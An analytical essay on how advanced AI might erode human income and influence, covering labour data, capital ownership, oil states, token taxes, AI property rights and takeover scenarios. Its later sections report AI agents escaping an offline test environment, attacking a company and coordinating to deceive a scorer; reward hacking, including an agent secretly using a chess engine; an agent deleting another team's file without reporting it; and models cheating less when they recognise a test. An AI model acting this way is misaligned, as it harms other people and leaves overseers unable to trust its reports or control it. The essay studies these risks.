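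Broader figures show less of an effect. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw signs in September that the American labour market's recovery was regaining momentum. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest the effect may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment, which would fit the ADP results for young workers.

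*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes AI's economic effects so far as relatively muted, which could mean that AI will change little or that a large change has only just begun. It sets out three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, AI makes the economy 1.6% larger than it would otherwise have been and hardly affects unemployment. In the most extreme, the economy is 32% larger, labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five people in office and professional occupations is out of work.

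In that extreme scenario, pay for office and professional work is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, but pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. Electricians and builders earn more because their work is still needed and there is much more output to share. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could expose their jobs to automation too.

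## Could people keep income and influence without their work being needed?

Falling wages would not necessarily make people poor, because people also live on dividends, rent, pensions and benefits. Matthew Barnett thinks wages will probably drop below subsistence within a century, but he is otherwise optimistic. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring this future about as soon as possible.

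Barnett and colleagues expect adults to stop working much as children did. Farm children once started helping at about five because their families could not afford to let them sit idle. Machines made the families richer, the children went to school, and governments then outlawed most child labour. Over the past century, public social spending in developed countries rose from single-digit percentages of national income to between 15% and 35%, and most of it supports people for whom work is hard or unproductive.

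They also calculate that if the American economy and its tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. For about 267 million adults, that comes to $40 trillion, which is only 13% of an economy ten times today's $30 trillion or so.

### A small share of a much larger economy

Shareholders would not need the government's help to keep an income. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year and owns $50,000 of shares that pay a 4% dividend, or $2,000 a year. They then lose their job, and the economy starts doubling every two years, slightly faster than the 26 months Binder calculated for a fully automated economy that still feeds and houses people. If the dividends grow with the economy, they will exceed the old wage within ten years. At 2% growth, the same rise would take about 175 years.

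However, the owner's share of the economy may shrink as new companies and new owners take over more of it. If the owner loses a fraction *d* of that share each year, the income after *t* years is

$$2{,}000 \times 2^{t/2} \times (1-d)^{t}$$

| Years | Share stays constant | Share shrinks 10% a year | Share shrinks 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 | $64,000 | $22,000 | $1,800 |
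| 20 | $2,048,000 | $249,000 | $1,600 |

In the middle column, the owner is rich after twenty years but has only 12% of the original share. If influence depends on how much of the economy a person owns rather than how much they can buy, this owner has lost most of it. For the owner's income to fall, the share must halve faster than the economy doubles, which here means it must shrink by more than about 29% a year.

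Most people own far too little capital for it to soon replace work as their source of income and influence. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that in 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public stock held by households, and the poorer half owned 1%. The average household in the top group therefore owned about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

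Many people own homes, but Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation, since it isn't used to make chips, robots or energy. The best investments may also be closed to small savers. The share of American corporate capital in privately held companies has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, and many AI companies are privately held.

The outlook is worse for poor countries. They have been catching up with rich ones by combining cheap labour with imported equipment. Trammell and Patel argue that if labour were no longer needed, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it already had. Oil and minerals would help only some poor countries, because natural resources earn about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own a large share of those in poor countries (about half in South Africa).

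Charity could in principle cover everybody. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, giving 1% of it to people abroad would provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. At one doubling every two years, this would take 32 years, a long time to wait without wages, and nothing would oblige the billionaires to give.

So for most of humanity, the optimistic case depends on transfers that someone has to keep choosing to pay. Barnett and colleagues think democracies will, because if rich people controlled politics, they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. This is good evidence about the past century, but throughout that century the rich, and the governments that taxed them, needed other people's work.

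### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies treat people well in large part because they need people's work. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because no economy, state or culture has ever run without human work and cooperation. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

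Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers receive about 60% of the income. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. If AI did the work, the money would go to its owners or be spent on more AI, and companies would change what they make to match. Strikes would no longer hurt employers, and an industry that decent people refused to work for could staff itself with AI.

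Some of this could happen before AI is ready. A student who expects AI to read scans in ten years has little reason to train as a radiologist now. Hospitals then have fewer radiologists to hire, which gives them another reason to buy the AI.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links mass schooling and wider political rights to governments' need for skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator has to worry that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd from their own towns. Drones would remove that worry, and a government with good enough surveillance might prevent the crowd from gathering.

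The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, which might allow harmful ones to spread without that limit. The best example so far is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people did most of the spreading, and the harm was small.

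Sahoo (2026) considers culture the most dangerous of the three in *Memetic Capture* because it shapes what people want. People notice when they lose a job, but they may not notice that their values have drifted. That could be true, but the claim is very hard to test because people would look equally contented whether AI had served them well or changed their values.

### Why the three may not protect each other

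A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a generous income. People could eat, but they would depend on the state for everything, while the state would no longer depend on their work or their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. The economic problem would become a political one, and people would have less leverage to solve it than before.

Institutions also influence one another in harmful ways. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to sway lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that gained from replacing people with AI could do the same, and each success would bring them more money for the next campaign.

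Elections might go on as usual. Ministers would still make the decisions, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Voters would also get their news and advice from AI. If a government then ignored an election result, it would not face a general strike, tax revolt or mutiny.

This is a good reason to think that one support for democracy would weaken, but it doesn't show how much democracy depends on that support. Governments also accept electoral defeat out of habit, respect for law and fear of rival politicians. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how much each contributes.

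Trammell and Patel also suggest that people might keep a say because they could do damage, even if their work was no longer needed. They mention engineered viruses as the kind of threat that might become widely available, and hope for a milder version that would be enough to demand a voice. In a comment under the essay, a commenter who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" replies that such weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a motive to keep its population small and confined. The reply is convincing, and a democracy that relied on its citizens' ability to start epidemics would be a poor goal anyway.

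### Handing over decisions

People could also lose influence while keeping every legal right, if they handed most decisions to AI because it decided better than they did. AI Impacts calls this argument "loss of control via inferiority."

Suppose the trustees of a pension fund ask an AI where to invest. In the first year they reject a third of its advice, and the investments they reject do better than the ones they picked. By the third year they approve everything. They can still dismiss the AI, but only by replacing it with another, and they can judge which gives better advice only by past returns.

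AI Impacts notes that people already use software that far outperforms them without losing power. A navigation app gives every turn, but the driver chooses the destination and soon notices if the car is in the wrong town. Delegation is fairly safe when people set the goal, can recognise failure and can switch to something else, as a driver can. The trustees can do all three for the fund's returns, but not for a question such as whether its votes at company meetings served its members well over thirty years.

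The other counterargument is that people can make AI systems compete for their trust, as they do with companies. Companies are also more capable than any individual, and they mostly haven't overpowered their customers. But companies consist of people, and competition mainly improves what customers can see. It would therefore protect people well when they choose a navigation app but poorly when they choose an adviser on foreign policy.

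Some people already hand over personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find those that might lead a person to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

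Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the most common kind alone would occur about 76,000 times. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

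In one typical pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them and came back for the next, and some later regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. In a separate set of conversations with user ratings, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average. These conversations also became more common during 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

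The approval ratings are the most worrying result for the inferiority argument, since they suggest that competition for users could reward AI that takes over too much. But the study provides very little evidence about whole societies. Its main sample covers only one week, and all the conversations come from one product. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, without a comparison group of people who asked a friend instead. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment also ignores a person's power in the world, so a prisoner who sees the situation clearly and acts on sincere values is not disempowered. A country could therefore have a disempowerment rate of zero even if its government ignored its voters.

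### Landowners after the factory

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that influence based on ownership would last, though ownership looks like a firmer basis than advice or goodwill. He cites Europe's aristocracy as a precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the wealth and controlled politics. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, so the landowners, who had the money, should have ended up owning them. Yet within one or two centuries, the aristocracy had become a minor or irrelevant force.

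Millidge gives several reasons why landowners did not keep their position as industry grew. The most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories, and being good at managing land did not necessarily make someone a good judge of steam engines. Owners could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms, which often started with a small loan and then grew by reinvesting their profits instead of raising more money. Index funds have the same limitation today, since they hold large companies and miss most start-ups. Investors also know less than the people who run a business, so founders and managers keep some of the gains. If AI ran the businesses, it would have the better information. If the law let AI systems keep what they earned, or if they found ways around the law, the human share would shrink year by year.

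Millidge gives reasons to expect *d* in the earlier table to be above zero but doesn't estimate its size. Readers of the essay point out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. The Grosvenor family, for instance, still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. But British landowners as a class lost power, and in 1911 the House of Lords gave up its veto over most laws. Their position resembles that of the owner in the table's middle column, who has more money but less influence.

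Another reader makes a better objection, which is that aristocrats lost ground because the industrialists worked for themselves. If AI systems reliably served their owners, those owners would be like aristocrats who also owned a matching share of the inventors and managers, all devoted to the family's interests. Millidge's argument is therefore much weaker if engineers can make AI loyal, though it would still apply to people with no AI of their own.

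*Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of Trammell and Patel's essay, quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who doubts that today's property law would survive AI this powerful. Property law has failed to protect owners before, as when Russian landowners lost their estates to people with guns in 1917.

Japan's samurai are a closer match for people who live on transfers. They were hereditary warriors, and the state paid them stipends long after they had stopped fighting wars. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, which gave it a cheaper army. Three years later it replaced the stipends with bonds that paid most samurai much less. Some of them rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them. Many others did well as officials, teachers and businessmen, but that requires an economy that still has work for people.

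### States that live on oil

Governments with oil need their citizens' taxes less, so they offer a partial test of Kulveit's mechanism. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI would put every government in this position. States build schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A state that earned its money from AI companies would get no such return. The paper suggests watching where government revenue comes from. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average developed country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

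*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in minerals to have slower growth and more poverty. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals worth trillions of dollars, yet nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway has an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen and one of the highest standards of living in the world. A reader of the paper fairly objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

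The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout that time. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think the threat of revolt made the difference, because it gave Oman's sultan a reason to share the money.

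Resource income doesn't necessarily make a population poor. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, wrongly include Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, writes that the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing. But that concerns the economic version of the curse and offers little evidence about whether rulers neglect people they don't need.

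Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before the income from AI arrived. Oman is a less encouraging example, because if its ruler was generous out of fear of revolt, drones and surveillance that made revolt hopeless would remove his reason to be generous.

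Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to show how well people can live on others' work. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. But citizens have little political power. In 2024 they approved a constitutional change that ended elections to the national legislature, after the country had held just one. Qatar is therefore evidence that people can keep an income without their work being needed, but not that they can keep influence. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes an essay that describes the best outcome in similar terms, as a richer, more unequal and nearly static Norway where most people have no chance of affecting the wider world.

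No oil state has ever stopped needing people altogether, so oil states are limited evidence of what would happen if one did. Norwegians still fund most of their government's budget and staff its army and ministries, so Norway's success can't show that democracy would survive if the government didn't depend on its citizens. Equatorial Guinea's failure doesn't show that democracy would collapse, because the country was never a functioning democracy.

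### Pensioners and the vote

Pensioners come closer than anyone to keeping income and influence without working. In every year but one since 2011, Britain has raised the state pension by whichever was highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. Older people vote in large numbers, and politicians of all parties have been afraid to end this policy. Pensioners can't threaten to strike and few of them could fight, so voting evidently gives them some power by itself.

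People who depend on government payments can lose income when the government runs short of money. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 because its creditors demanded it and the government could not borrow elsewhere. An automated economy would probably have plenty of money, so this danger seems smaller than the political one.

Pensioners also have allies among workers, who expect to be old one day and would have to support their parents if the state did not. After full automation, almost every voter would be in the pensioners' position, so generous transfers would easily win a majority. But pensioners have always voted in countries whose soldiers, police and officials were people, most of whom had parents drawing a pension. Their success strongly suggests that people without jobs would vote themselves an income, but it is much weaker evidence that a government run by machines would keep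 paying it.

### Spreading ownership

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a steep tax on large fortunes, with the proceeds going to people as capital, so that ownership itself stays widely spread. They would tax large inheritances in particular and might give every child a starting sum. Governments could also help small savers pool their money to invest in private companies. They also consider limiting how much of their capital people may spend, so that the poorest don't sell everything and end up with nothing to live on.

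Taxes on capital are hard to maintain because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor reinvests all returns in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after nearly a decade if returns were 5% a year, but in less than a year if they were 100%. Full automation would raise returns and remove the need to stay near skilled workers. Countries would then have to agree on a common tax, even though each would gain more than before by undercutting it.

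A public fund is simpler, but it leaves the state in charge of the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to it. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away. People would need to have a stake in either before their work lost its value, because afterwards they would have little to bargain with.

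### Taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the tokens that AI companies bill their customers for. If a customer's use cost $1 and the rate were 10%, the company would owe the government 10 cents. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries without their own AI companies would get revenue too. The firms that rent out the computers would check the token counts. If they could not verify a count from outside, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed, they would inspect the system itself.

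Paying every American adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2.7 trillion. A 10% token tax would raise that much only if taxable sales reached $27 trillion a year, nearly as much as the whole American economy produces now. The tax would cover only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a freight company that replaced its staff with AI agents would pay nothing on the tokens those agents used. An ordinary sales tax on the freight would capture some of the value of their work, without anyone having to count tokens.

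Irwin and colleagues discuss other objections, including that countries with leading AI companies could block the tax and that people could run models on their own machines. Their best argument is that governments should pass such laws before they lose the incentive to. A token tax could be a useful first step. But a state that relied on it would be funded like an oil state, so the tax would secure people's income without helping them keep their influence.

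### Property rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They start from a prisoner's dilemma between people and AI, in which each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, although both would be better off at peace. People can currently shut an AI down or take whatever it has, so an AI with its own goals has little to lose by striking first. People who know this have a reason to strike before it does.

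Contracts would make peace profitable. Suppose an AI could gain 100, after its losses in the fight, by seizing what people own, or earn 10 a year by trading with them. If it discounts future gains by 5% a year, endless trade is worth 10/0.05 = 200, so it prefers to trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to suffer needless harm would not have this effect, because it gives neither side anything to sell. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI points out that companies and states, which are powerful and not human, already have such economic rights. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same rights, as groundwork for growth on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution.

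The idea protects people only while they have something worth buying. If trade with people earned the AI 4 a year instead of 10, that trade would be worth 80, and the AI would gain more by seizing their property. Human work would be losing its value just when people most needed the protection. They could still offer land, capital or permission to operate, but an AI could take the land and capital by force.

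These rights also address takeover more than competition. An AI that can own property can save, invest and legally grow richer than its former owners, which is what Millidge fears. Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership among their possible remedies. A government could not fully adopt both the rights and the limits, and its choice depends on whether it is more worried about AI fighting people for property or earning it.

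## Would AI systems that are not hostile still leave people enough to live on?

An AI that earned its property instead of fighting for it could still leave people without enough to eat. People need farmland, water, energy and clean air, and machines can use most of these for other purposes. Even if no one meant them harm, people could run short because the owners of machines outbid them or because industry spoiled what they need.

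The Bengal famine of 1943 is an example of people being outbid for food. Wartime spending pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers, and between two and three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen later calculated that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, though some historians think the shortage was worse. The authorities supplied cheap food to workers in Calcutta's war industries because they needed their labour, but they had no such reason to feed the rural poor.

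Heat is an example of spoiling. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, and humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. A machine economy that drew 60 times as much from nuclear or fossil fuels would release about 2.4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, nearly as much as the net warming effect of all human activity so far. At the 26-month doubling time that Binder calculated, growth to that size would take about 13 years. Six and a half years later, the effect would be eight times as strong, and much of the planet would be too hot for people. Solar power would add far less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. The machines' owners would have some reason to stop, because heat makes chips harder to cool, but machines can work at temperatures that would kill a person.

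### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which competition alone leads to this kind of harm, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It goes as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Software companies turn it into an assistant that studies a firm's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff.
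2. Firms that automate less fall behind, so the software replaces managers in nearly every industry, including some chief executives.
3. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it.
4. Within a few years, most of these firms replace all their human workers, who get generous retirement packages. Everyone enjoys a flood of cheap goods.
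5. Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Antitrust law is no help, because it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing very well.
6. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are dangerous, people depend on them and their sites are too well defended to shut down.
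7. The firms no longer need to keep people content. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines can do without, gradually run out.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either loosen theirs or become irrelevant. A much faster version starts with autonomous trading programs that give away 10,000 houses a day. By the second year, they are covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day.

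Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the same way, shutting down one company or repairing one AI system would not change where the economy was heading. Critch therefore wants both ways to reduce the competitive pressure and AI systems that care whether people survive.

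Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected that the story gives no reason why a firm that serves its shareholders would act against them. Shareholders have to eat, he argued, so if food ran short, an AI working for them should put as much effort into farms as it had into factories. Critch answered that boards would tell their AI systems to stop consulting them, because consultation slows a firm down, even though each board would want all the others to consult more. He also treats alignment as a matter of degree. A system that kept 99.99% of its alignment at each of a million steps would end up with almost none.

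That calculation seems too pessimistic, because it assumes that the errors all push in the same direction and that nobody corrects them. Christiano's objection is convincing for farmland, which has an owner and a price, as long as people still own the firms. It is weaker for the climate, because a firm that cut its waste heat would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone else, including its competitors. Oxygen is also unowned, but the air holds so much of it that burning fuel currently removes only about 0.002% a year.

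### The price of a little sunlight

Some supporters of faster AI development answer that space is enormous, so superintelligent machines would have no need of the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded). Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep the Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that now reaches us. With *r* as the Earth's radius and *d* as its distance from the Sun, that share of the Sun's output is

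$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{r^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same fraction of $170 billion, the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77.

Arnault could afford to give away $77 about two billion times, but he doesn't give it to everyone who would like it. There are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on, so any particular one would probably get nothing unless he cared about it. In 2019 his family and company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild Notre-Dame because it mattered to them. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent indifferent to people has no reason to give something up for them, even if it would lose very little. People could not count on buying the sunlight either, since the AI would probably produce more with it than they could.

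This shows that the size of the solar system would not protect people from an AI with no interest in them, but not that an AI would want the whole Sun. To argue for that, Yudkowsky points to how companies train AI. In a 2024 test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found an exposed control interface and launched a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret the model was looking for. Its training had rewarded chains of reasoning that reached the right answer, which taught it to notice errors and try another route.

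*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the automatic scorer.

Both cases are good evidence that training makes AI systems persistent, but weaker evidence that it makes them want unlimited resources. o1 only had to find the secret, and a chess program stops when the game is over. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI ran off to live in the woods on one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. This seems right, so a single expansive AI might be enough to leave people too little to live on, however many modest ones there were.

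### How much kindness would be enough?

Christiano has argued in online discussions that people would probably need very little goodwill from AI to survive, because sparing them would take so few of its resources. In a simple model, let *c* be the share of an AI's resources needed to keep people alive, and *v* the value the AI places on their survival, as a fraction of the value it places on everything it could do with all its resources. If each unit of resources is about as useful to the AI as the next, it spares people when *v* is greater than *c*.

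| What the AI leaves for people | Share of what it could use |
|---|---|
| Today's farmland, while it has only the Earth's ice-free land | More than a third |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth, once it collects the Sun's whole output | 4.5 in 10 billion |
| 800 billion watts, at the same stage | 2 in a million billion |

The last row is Yudkowsky's own figure for running eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each. An AI that valued human survival at one part in a million would easily leave the Earth its sunlight in the distant future, but it might take the farmland long before then. The AI could reduce the first figure by growing food in stacked greenhouses, but only if it cared enough to build them.

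The two sides also disagree about whether *v* would be above zero. Christiano's case depends on AI having many weak preferences, at least one of which favours people. That is plausible for systems trained on human writing and trained to be helpful, since most people care a little about weaker creatures. Yudkowsky expects training to leave a superintelligence with a jumble of accidental goals, and thinks human welfare is very unlikely to be among them.

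People's treatment of wildlife gives some support to both. By one estimate from 2020, the world spends about $130 billion a year on protecting nature, which is more than 0.1% of its output and about three million times the fraction in the sunlight argument. Yet people drive species to extinction because the forest a species needs is valuable to someone now. An AI with a weak wish to preserve humanity could also satisfy it in a way most people would hate, by keeping a few hundred people in a reserve, as zoos do with rare animals. The possibility that an AI would give up a small share of its resources out of kindness is therefore a better reason to doubt that everyone would die than to expect that most people would live well.

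### Would the kind ones be left behind?

Even if some AI systems were kind, they might not be the ones that spread. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, because selfish systems will out-compete the rest. Natural selection can happen without genes if three conditions listed by the biologist Richard Lewontin are met: individuals vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI meets all three, since companies run many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

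Web browsers meet them too. Microsoft once gave Internet Explorer major advantages, but users left for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Even if it rarely does them, its owner will tend to grow faster over time. Hendrycks calls any trait selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to an AI that takes over people's jobs without knowing what a human is.

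The mathematics comes from the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in any population. When copies are exact, it is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_i, z_i)}{\bar{n}}$$

where $z_i$ is the trait of individual *i*, $n_i$ is the number of copies it leaves, $\bar{n}$ is the average number of copies, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative if individuals with more of the trait leave fewer copies. Let *z* be 1 for an AI that spends on people and 0 for one that doesn't. If half of all AIs spend on people and grow 1.99-fold a year while the others double, the share that spend on people falls from 50% to 49.87% in the first year.

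Such small losses compound. An AI that gives up 1% of its growth grows by 99% a year instead of 100%, so after *t* years its size relative to its rivals is $(1.99/2)^t$. The table also shows an AI that gives up 10%.

| Years | Gives up 1% of growth | Gives up 10% of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 44 | 80% | 10% |
| 100 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | practically nothing |

Nothing could double every year for a thousand years, though. The Sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, only 44 doublings from humanity's present energy use. An AI that gave up 1% would still be 80% as large as its rivals when they had claimed all of the Sun's output. After that they would have to travel to other stars, the nearest more than four light years away, so they could no longer double every year.

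But 1% may be far too low for the early years. In Binder's calculation for a fully automated economy, consumption by people cuts the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32. After ten years, an economy that kept up this consumption would be about a fifteenth the size of one that supported nobody. Critch made a similar point to Christiano. He agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he expected systems that ignored people to pull ahead quickly at the start. Keeping people alive would take far fewer resources than maintaining their present consumption, so the handicap lies between the 1% estimate and Binder's.

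### Growing first, owning land and choosing traits

The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that kind agents need not fall behind, because they can grow first and pursue their other goals later. He imagines two civilisations racing to settle the universe, one that wants to fill it with happy lives and one that wants only to expand. The first can expand just as fast as the second and start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Its probes need to carry only one extra instruction, perhaps a billionth of their stored data. Shulman suggests that this might slow them by a trillionth, leaving them a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of 10 billion light years.

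The universe is expanding and only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race ends before that handicap can decide it. With unlimited space, even that handicap would eventually be decisive. Digital copies can also check themselves for errors, which makes it easier to keep the original goal. Robin Hanson, an economist who has studied such races, largely agreed but said the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

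Shulman's reply is a strong answer to the claim that competition must eliminate kind values. It offers much less reassurance about people alive during the growth period, because they can't postpone eating. If an AI put everything into growth for twenty years, everyone would starve before it began to help them. It would have to provide food from the beginning, when diverting resources reduces its later growth the most.

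Secure property would help people sooner. A family that owns a farm can go on growing potatoes next to a company a billion times richer, as long as the company can't take the farm. The family's share of the world's wealth would shrink almost to nothing, but they would still have enough to eat. Christiano therefore expects competition to do harm mainly where property is insecure, for instance in a race for unclaimed resources in space or a war between blocs that reinvest different shares of their income. But property rights would not protect tenants whose landlord got a better offer from a data centre operator, nor would they protect the climate, which nobody owns.

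The remaining reply is that developers choose what AI is like, because they can retrain or discard a model that behaves badly. Hendrycks answers that careful developers will lose customers to careless ones, and that an AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. Buyers have a strong reason to avoid agents that cheat them but much less reason to avoid agents that are ruthless with other people, so the market should be more reliable at producing agents that are loyal to their owners than agents that treat everyone else well.

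### What AI conduct so far can show

Tests of cheating are some of the best public evidence on whether developers control such traits. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report it. This is a small-scale example of crowding out, because the agent was not hostile to the other team.

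OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of the 20 models. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, though the uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). These differences between companies and generations suggest that developers have a lot of influence over how often their models cheat. Some of the most capable models also cheat the least, so honesty doesn't seem to be much of a commercial disadvantage yet.

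Low scores may partly reflect an ability to recognise tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

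High scores can also mislead. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to show its own ability at chess, and Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five games. Some apparent cheating may therefore come from unclear instructions, though Astra's failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse.

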